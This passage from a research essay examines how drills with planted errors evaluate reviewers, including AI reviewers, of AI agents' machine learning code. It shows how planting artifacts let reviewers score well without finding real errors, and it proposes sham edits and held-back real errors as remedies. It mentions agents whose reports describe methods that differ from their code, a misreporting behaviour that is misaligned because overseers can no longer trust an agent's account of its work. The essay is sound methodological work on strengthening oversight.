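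Some errors planted in a paper's text can be found without the code. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes one in which the researchers changed a sentence about separate data splits to say that training and evaluation used the same split. Another section of the paper still described the separate splits, so a careful reader can find this apparent leakage error by noticing the contradiction.

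Errors of this sort are worth including in a drill because agents often describe methods that differ from their code. But finding them is weak evidence that a reviewer can find silent errors in the code, which can leave no inconsistency in the run record. An AI tool that searches records quickly could greatly improve a reviewer's score on altered reports but help much less with unfair baselines.

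### An experiment that would settle it

To find out whether planted bugs are as hard as real errors in agents' machine learning code, an experimenter needs both in the same hosts. The experimenter could start with runs in which an agent made a real error, such as a leak, and prepare three versions of each:

- The real version keeps the agent's error.
- The clean version has that error corrected and nothing else changed.
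- The planted version is the clean version with a new leak, planted by someone who knows that it should be a leak but has never seen the original one.

The two faulty versions then share nearly all of their code, unlike Mahmud's. The experimenter reruns all three versions and has the same agent write all the reports, so that each report fits its results. Before anyone reviews the hosts, auditors check that both leaks do harm and that the clean version has no other serious error.

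Each reviewer sees a given host only once, in one of the three versions, because comparing two versions would reveal the error. If the experimenter divides the reviewers into three groups and rotates the versions among them, every group reviews some real, planted and clean items. Reviewers don't know which version they have, and they get credit only for explaining the error, because a reviewer can flag faulty work for a bad reason. In Mahmud's full benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explained only 41%.

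The comparison also needs the false-alarm rate, measured on the clean versions, because miss rates alone could mislead. On the 42 hardware designs, GPT-4.1 missed one real bug and one mutant, but this is weak evidence that the two were equally hard to find. It also rejected almost half of the correct modules, and a reviewer that flags so much will miss few bugs of either kind. When Mahmud made GPT-4.1 reason before giving its verdict, its false-alarm rate on the full benchmark fell from 59% to 19%, and the share of bugs it missed rose from 1.8% to 8.8%.

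The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers find 50% of the real leaks and 65% of the planted ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a standard test at the 5% level, one needs about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.5\times0.5+0.65\times0.35)}{0.15^2}\approx 166$$

reviews of each version, or about 500 in all. With 20 hosts, eight or nine people would review each version. At the 7% leakage rate assumed earlier, finding 20 suitable hosts would take about 286 runs. The formula assumes that all reviews are independent. Reviews of the same host or by the same person are not, so the real number could well be higher.

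It takes even more reviews to show that planted and real errors are equally hard to find, because a test that finds no significant difference may have too few reviews to detect one. With 166 reviews of each version and recall near 50%, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 11 points either way. Even if the measured recalls were identical, the true recall could still be ten points higher for planted leaks. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 770 reviews of each version. Experimenters should decide in advance how large a gap would be acceptable. They should also repeat the comparison for unfair baselines and other kinds of error, because leaks may be easier to imitate than those are.

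A bias would remain because auditors can supply only the real errors they managed to find, so measured recall on real errors will tend to be too high. If planted leaks still turned out easier to find, the true gap would probably be larger than the measured one. Even if planted and real leaks turned out equally hard to find, the planted ones could still be easier than the real leaks that no auditor has found.

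## How reviewers learn to spot the planting instead of the error

A comparison of planted and real errors only describes reviewers who are new to the drill. After months of practice, a reviewer may find far more planted bugs than at first but no more real errors, because they have learned to spot planting artifacts. These are traces of the planting process that let a reviewer find a bug without understanding the error.

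### Traces in the code, the record and the series

A reviewer can spot the first three artifacts in this table from a single item, but has to see several items to spot the other three.

| Artifact | Example | Shortcut for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Odd names or comments | A metric bug uses a variable called `per_batch_accuracies` in a script full of names like `X_tr` | Look for lines in a different style |
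| One changed line that doesn't suit its neighbours | The selector learns from all the rows, but the next line still transforms three separate sets | Look for leftovers of the clean version |
| Logs that no longer match the code | The log lists 50 tuning trials for a baseline that the code never tunes | Compare the log with the code |
| Always one bug per item | Every script has a leak or a metric bug, never both | Stop reading after the first find |
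| Favourite files | Every bug is in the main script | Skip the data loader |
| A repeated catalogue | The same four flaws come up every month | Run four text searches |

A bug planted in clean code often leaves evidence that the author knew better. Suppose the organiser creates the shape error by deleting `.squeeze(1)` from the example script's loss and changes nothing else:

```python
def loss(pred, target):                     # pred: shape (n, 1); target: shape (n,)
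    return ((pred - target) ** 2).mean()
```

An agent that had just written the two shapes in a comment would be unlikely to forget them one line later, and the comment shows the reviewer where the mistake is.

Bundt and colleagues show a cruder case, in which the tool LAVA added calls to functions named `lava_set` and `lava_get`. A text search for those names would find every bug of that type. The researchers warn that such differences between planted and real bugs allow fuzzers to "optimize for the benchmark".

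Stopping after the first error works in the drill, but elsewhere it can cause a reviewer to miss others. Shen and colleagues found 33 inconsistencies in 28 flawed repositories, so a reviewer who always stopped after the first one in each repository would have missed five.

### Why practice rewards the wrong habit

An organiser can tell reviewers about every planted bug on the day of the review, but reviewers seldom find out that they missed a real error. Most of their feedback therefore comes from planted bugs, and it rewards them for noticing any sign that a bug was planted.

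In a hypothetical set of 100 items, 20 contain a planted bug, 20 contain a real error and 60 are sound. The organiser gives feedback on every planted bug, but only one in ten real errors comes to light. A reviewer who reads carefully finds ten planted bugs and ten real errors, and feedback confirms all ten planted bugs but only one of the real errors. Another reviewer looks only for a trace of the planting that 18 of the planted bugs share, and feedback confirms all 18. The second reviewer has more confirmed finds, 18 to 11, despite finding none of the real errors.

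Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. Certain code may simply start to feel suspicious, and the drill keeps confirming the feeling.

### Projected bombs in airport baggage

Airports have run a similar drill, called threat image projection, for years. The system adds pre-recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to a few percent of the images of passengers' bags. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a projection. Real bombs and guns are very rare, so nearly all the ones screeners find are projections.

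Screeners had told an ethnographer that they recognise some projections because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projections from one airport to find out how common this is (*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). In 24% of the images, the threat lay at an odd angle to its surroundings or seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In 26%, the scenario was unrealistic, for example a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. About a third of the images had at least one of these problems.

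But the effect on detection was small. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 other screeners search the same images. Threats at an odd angle were easier to find, but threats that passed through other objects were not. This is likely because an odd angle catches the eye early, whereas a screener has to tell two objects apart before noticing that one passes through the other. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%.

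The choice of bag mattered much more. The detection rate was about ten percentage points lower when images of uncluttered bags were left out. If real attackers prefer cluttered bags, testing with uncluttered ones inflates the airport's scores far more than visible artifacts do.

Familiarity with the images is harder to assess. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners over four years. The average hit rate rose, but they could not determine whether the screeners had become more skilled or had just learned the images. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, with four views of every threat. A screener with the average of 345 projections per half-year would see 2,760 in four years, and so would see each threat five or six times, or somewhat less often because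 the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year.

The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real items past the screeners. Screeners with higher projection scores did better in these tests too, so the scores give some indication of how well they detect real threats. But screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for projections. Separating skill from familiarity would require checking whether covert-test results rose along with projection scores.

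The problem could well be worse for code. The airport's software puts each threat in a random place in a new bag, whereas a single text search can find every leak planted by the same rule.

### Fake phishing emails

Many organisations send their staff fake phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks the link. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 such campaigns among 19,341 university employees. Of those who had clicked on one fake email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of the others. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people, but the click and the lesson together seem to have raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

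This increase was larger when the next email used similar persuasion cues. If employees had learned to recognise the cues of the fake emails, they should have resisted similar ones more easily, so the study does not support the idea that people learn the traces of the drill. It does suggest that what they learn depends on the particular cues. Lessons that marked the email's suspicious features made repeat clicks slightly more likely. Lessons about the emotions and mental shortcuts that such emails exploit, or about how to report them, largely removed the effect. By analogy, feedback in a review drill should probably explain how to find the error instead of pointing out what was odd about one script.

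A more worrying result comes from a bank with about 60,000 employees, half of whom received fake phishing emails during a two-week campaign. Doing, Barbaro and colleagues (2024) report in *An Analysis of Phishing Reporting Activity in a Bank* that reports of harmless emails seemed to rise during and after the campaign, but reports of real malicious emails did not. All ten fake emails were in English and had a manipulated link, while only 59% of the malicious emails that employees reported were in English and 65% had such a link.

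So employees may have become more suspicious without becoming more accurate. But the data cover only reported emails, so nobody can calculate recall, and there may have been fewer attacks after the campaign. Employees also reported malicious emails with features that the training hadn't emphasised. Doing and colleagues take this as a hint that employees weren't just matching patterns.

Phishing training is a weak test of artifact learning, because it may teach people very little of any kind. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) ran an eight-month randomised experiment with ten campaigns and over 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation, and concluded in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* that the training had limited value. Employees also see phishing emails while doing other work, whereas a reviewer has been asked to look for errors and has time to notice patterns.

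### Datasets with the answer in half the question

Language datasets give the clearest evidence that the way examples are produced leaves traces in them. In a task called natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed people a first sentence and asked them to write a second one of each type.

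In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair. It was right 67% of the time, when it should have done no better than always choosing the most common answer, which is right 34% of the time. Writers had often produced contradictions by adding words like "nobody" or "never", and had made the neutral sentences longer by adding a purpose. Some of these habits probably came from the example in the instructions, where dogs in a field became "animals outdoors" in one sentence and ran "to catch a stick" in another.

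Models that saw both sentences benefited from the same clues. The best of three scored 86.5% overall, with 93.4% on the items that the classifier that saw only one sentence had got right and 72.7% on the rest. Some of this gap may arise because the second group is harder for other reasons.

An organiser who asks a person or a language model for "a subtle bug" is requesting errors in much the same way. When Sonwane and colleagues requested bugs, for instance, the results mostly resembled the five examples in the instructions. Switching to another model may not help. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in sentences written by language models, and classifiers trained on one model's sentences worked much better on other models' sentences than on those written by people.

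The clues also remain after a dataset is in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still finds that "nobody", "no" and "never" in SNLI's second sentences point to a contradiction.

### Bug detectors that learned from planted bugs

Programs that learn to detect bugs have the same problem with code. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) describes a model trained to find places where a programmer had used the wrong variable. Half of its training examples contained a bug planted at random. The model was almost perfect on new planted bugs. When these were replaced with real bugs from public repositories, recall fell by 56% and precision, the share of flags that are correct, fell by 7%.

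They then added a large amount of bug-free code, as in a real repository, and precision dropped to 3%. The rarity of bugs alone can cause such a drop, even without planting artifacts. Suppose a detector finds 40% of the bugs and flags 5% of bug-free functions. If half of all functions have a bug, its precision is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.05) = 89%. With 200 bug-free functions for every buggy one, it is 0.4/(0.4 + 200 × 0.05) ≈ 4%. The loss of recall is therefore better evidence that the model had learned something peculiar to planted bugs.

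That detector had learned from hundreds of thousands of planted bugs. A person who sees 40 in a drill has far fewer chances to pick up a faint statistical pattern, but can spot an obvious one after two or three examples and explain it to a colleague. An AI reviewer trained on planted bugs can learn the faint patterns too, much as the detector did.

None of these studies followed people who review code. The eight reviewers in Queen and colleagues' experiment looked for planted errors, but each had only an hour, which is too short to show the effects of months of practice. An organiser therefore has to test within the drill itself whether reviewers are learning to spot the planting instead of the error.

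### Can judges tell planted bugs from real errors?

The most direct test is to show each judge 100 pairs of similar pieces of code, one with a real error and the other with a planted error of the same kind, and ask which error was planted. A judge who guesses gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so about 95% of such judges will get between 40 and 60.

A score in that range does not prove that the planted bugs pass for real ones. Suppose the judge always recognises a fifth of them by an obvious trace and guesses on the rest. The expected score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, and the judge's actual score will fall within the range for guessing slightly more often than not. With 400 pairs, that range narrows to 45–55%, and this judge would nearly always score above it. *Threat Image Projection (TIP) into X-ray images of cargo containers* reports no significant difference between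 real and projected threats, but that result does not prove they are indistinguishable either.

What reviewers are asked also affects what they report. When Riz à Porta and colleagues asked raters in 2022 whether an image looked artificial in general, the raters said yes 14% of the time. When asked about specific artifacts, they reported them 24% of the time. Judges of planted bugs should therefore get a list of possible traces as well as the general question.

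If judges pick out the planted bugs, artifacts are only one possible reason. The planted bugs may also be more severe, or be mistakes that an agent would never make. A classifier can help narrow this down if the organiser follows Gururangan and colleagues and hides the part that contains the answer. For the leak, that means removing the lines that select the features and leaving the rest of the code, the log and the file dates. If a classifier can still tell which runs have a planted leak, it must be using something other than the faulty lines. The real and planted errors have to come from similar hosts, though, or the classifier may just learn to recognise the hosts.

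### Does recall on real errors rise too?

A second test follows reviewers over time. The organiser sets aside some real errors, mixes a few into each month's items and never gives feedback on them. If recall on planted bugs rises from 50% to 80% while recall on these real errors rises from 50% to 55%, most of the improvement doesn't carry over to real errors.

This doesn't yet show that reviewers have learned a trace. They may have become better at finding leaks, because the drill contained many leaks, while most of the held-back errors were unfair baselines. That would be a real but narrow skill. To distinguish it from trace recognition, the organiser also needs planted bugs of a kind that reviewers haven't practised. Suppose the practice consisted only of planted leaks:

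| Later test item | If reviewers learned to find leaks | If reviewers learned the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Planted leak, made in the same way | Recall rises | Recall rises |
| Real leak | Recall rises | No change |
| Planted unfair baseline with the same trace | No change | Recall rises |
| Real unfair baseline | No change | No change |

An ordinary drill measures only the first row, but separating the two explanations takes the second and third. If recall rises in all four rows, reviewers have probably improved in general. If it rises in only the first three, they may have learned both. The planted leaks in the later test also have to be new to the reviewers, because otherwise the first row measures memory as well.

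The number of held-back errors limits this test's precision. If recall is near 50%, then with 20 reviews of real errors before practice and 20 after, the 95% interval for the change in recall is about 31 percentage points either way. With 100 reviews before and 100 after, the interval is still about 14 points either way.

In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) used planted and real errors to evaluate an AI system that checks other agents' work. In 637 pairs of faulty and clean runs, it detected 97% of the planted failures and flagged 2% of the clean runs. On 841 real agent errors from another collection, it did better than two other AI judges. Subtracting the 2% from the 97% corrects for a reviewer who flags everything, but it corrects for one who recognises planting only if the clean runs have gone through the same process as the faulty ones.

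### Do reviewers flag harmless edits?

A sham edit fills that gap. It is a harmless change made by the same process that plants the bugs. If a language model plants bugs by rewriting one function, the organiser also asks it to rewrite one function in some clean items without changing the result. In the example script, a sham edit could rewrite the loss like this:

```python
def loss(pred, target):
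    errors = pred.squeeze(1) - target
    return (errors ** 2).mean()
```

The organiser then compares how often reviewers flag clean items that have a sham edit with how often they flag clean items that nobody has touched. If they flag 15 of 50 with sham edits and 5 of 50 without, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 35, and something about the edits is making reviewers suspicious.

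A careful reviewer may have good reason to question a sham edit. For example, an edit that normalises the data before the split is harmless in most hosts but can still look suspicious. Reviewers should explain each flag so that these cases can be told apart from detected planting. "This line looks out of place" suggests that the reviewer noticed a trace of the planting, whereas a specific but mistaken objection suggests that the edit resembles a real error or makes the code harder to read.

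An equal number of flags can also mislead. A reviewer may notice each edited line, check it, see that it is harmless and move on. The trace then causes no false alarms, but it still shows the reviewer where to look, which helps a lot when the edit is a bug. Logging which files reviewers open first and how long they spend in them could reveal this.

Sham edits would also help explain why the models in *RTLReviewBench* missed fewer mutants than real bugs. If a one-token change attracts attention by itself, the models should flag correct modules with a harmless one-token change more often than unedited ones.

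### Remedies and what they cost

Rerunning the experiment makes the logs and results match the code again. The organiser should rerun clean items too, so that file dates don't reveal which ones are faulty. If each rerun cost as much as a whole paper did in Tang and colleagues' first run, 40 reruns would cost about $45,000, though rerunning only the experiment should be much cheaper. Rerunning doesn't remove odd names or leftover comments from the code.

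The agent that wrote the original script can tidy up both the clean and the planted version, in separate sessions and with the same instruction not to change what the code does. This removes most differences in style between them. But the agent may fix the planted bug or introduce a new one, so the organiser has to check every script again. The planted bugs that remain are those the agent failed to notice or chose to leave. That may make the drill more realistic, since the agent's own errors remain for similar reasons, but it also changes the mix of bugs.

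Sham edits in clean items can test for artifacts and also make those artifacts useless to reviewers. Suppose 40 of 100 items contain a planted bug, and all 40 have the same trace. Without sham edits, an item with the trace is always faulty. If sham edits leave the same trace in half of the 60 clean items, 40 of the 70 items with the trace are faulty, or 57%. If they leave it in all 60, the share falls to 40%, the same as for an item picked at random. Gururangan and colleagues recommend balancing clues in this way rather than deleting the items that contain them. They point out that removing every contradiction with the word "no" would make the word a sign that a sentence is not a contradiction. The main drawback of sham edits is that somebody has to confirm that each one is harmless.

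Balancing works only for traces that a sham edit can reproduce. The comment about shapes exposes the missing `squeeze` wherever the two occur together, even if many clean scripts have the same comment. *Tampered ML* instead required every edit to pass a check that nothing in the wording revealed it, but such a check can catch only traces that the checker recognises.

The number of planted bugs can vary between items. Of 40 items, 20 might have no planted bugs, 12 might have one, 6 might have two, and 2 might have three, for a total of 30 bugs. A reviewer who finds one bug then learns little about whether there are more. The drawbacks are that reviewers spend half of their time on items that measure only false alarms, and that two bugs in one script can hide each other's effects.

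Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace more images when the average hit rate approaches 90%, starting with the easiest. In a review drill, the organiser should retire the whole pattern, because a new script with the same `fit(X, y)` is hardly a new item. People can also learn about a test from others. In *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023), nine employees asked the support team about a fake phishing email, and the team told them it was an exercise and asked them not to tell their colleagues. Retiring easy items does lower scores, even if reviewers are as good as before. The organiser can keep a few items as a fixed standard, as long as reviewers never get feedback on them and don't see them often enough to remember them.

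Mixing real errors in with the planted ones changes what the feedback rewards. The bug detector built by He and colleagues trained first on about 147,000 functions with planted bugs and as many without, then on 626 real bugs among about 119,000 sound functions. It did worse when they left out either phase or merged the two. This suggests that people could start with planted bugs and finish with real errors at a realistic frequency, though it is only an analogy. However, a real error used for feedback can no longer serve as a held-back one.

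### Drills without feedback

Without feedback, reviewers aren't rewarded for noticing traces of planting, which makes some artifacts harmless, but not all. In a single test without feedback, reviewers can't learn the organiser's favourite files from their results, and they don't have time to become familiar with a catalogue of bugs. Withholding feedback is also an easy precaution when the only aim is measurement.

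But reviewers can notice some traces of planting without any feedback. A baggage screener will notice a planted threat that sits at an odd angle, and a code reviewer can see that a log records 50 tuning trials when the script runs none. Reviewers can also work out the answers for themselves. Someone who finds `- 0.06` after a baseline's accuracy knows that a person put it there, and will look for similar things in the next item. A reviewer who has seen the same unusual line in three scripts can tell that it is a planted bug without the organiser confirming it.

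Trainees need to know what they missed, but that feedback can also teach them to recognise the traces that planting leaves. The organiser therefore has to make those traces uninformative instead of hoping that nobody learns them.

Some artifacts are harmless even with feedback. The screeners in Riz à Porta and colleagues' study had worked with projected threats and instant feedback for years, but threats that passed through other objects were no easier for them to find. A slightly odd variable name in a planted leak may also be harmless if reviewers notice it only after tracing the data and finding the leak. Sham edits with equally odd names would show whether such names attract attention earlier.
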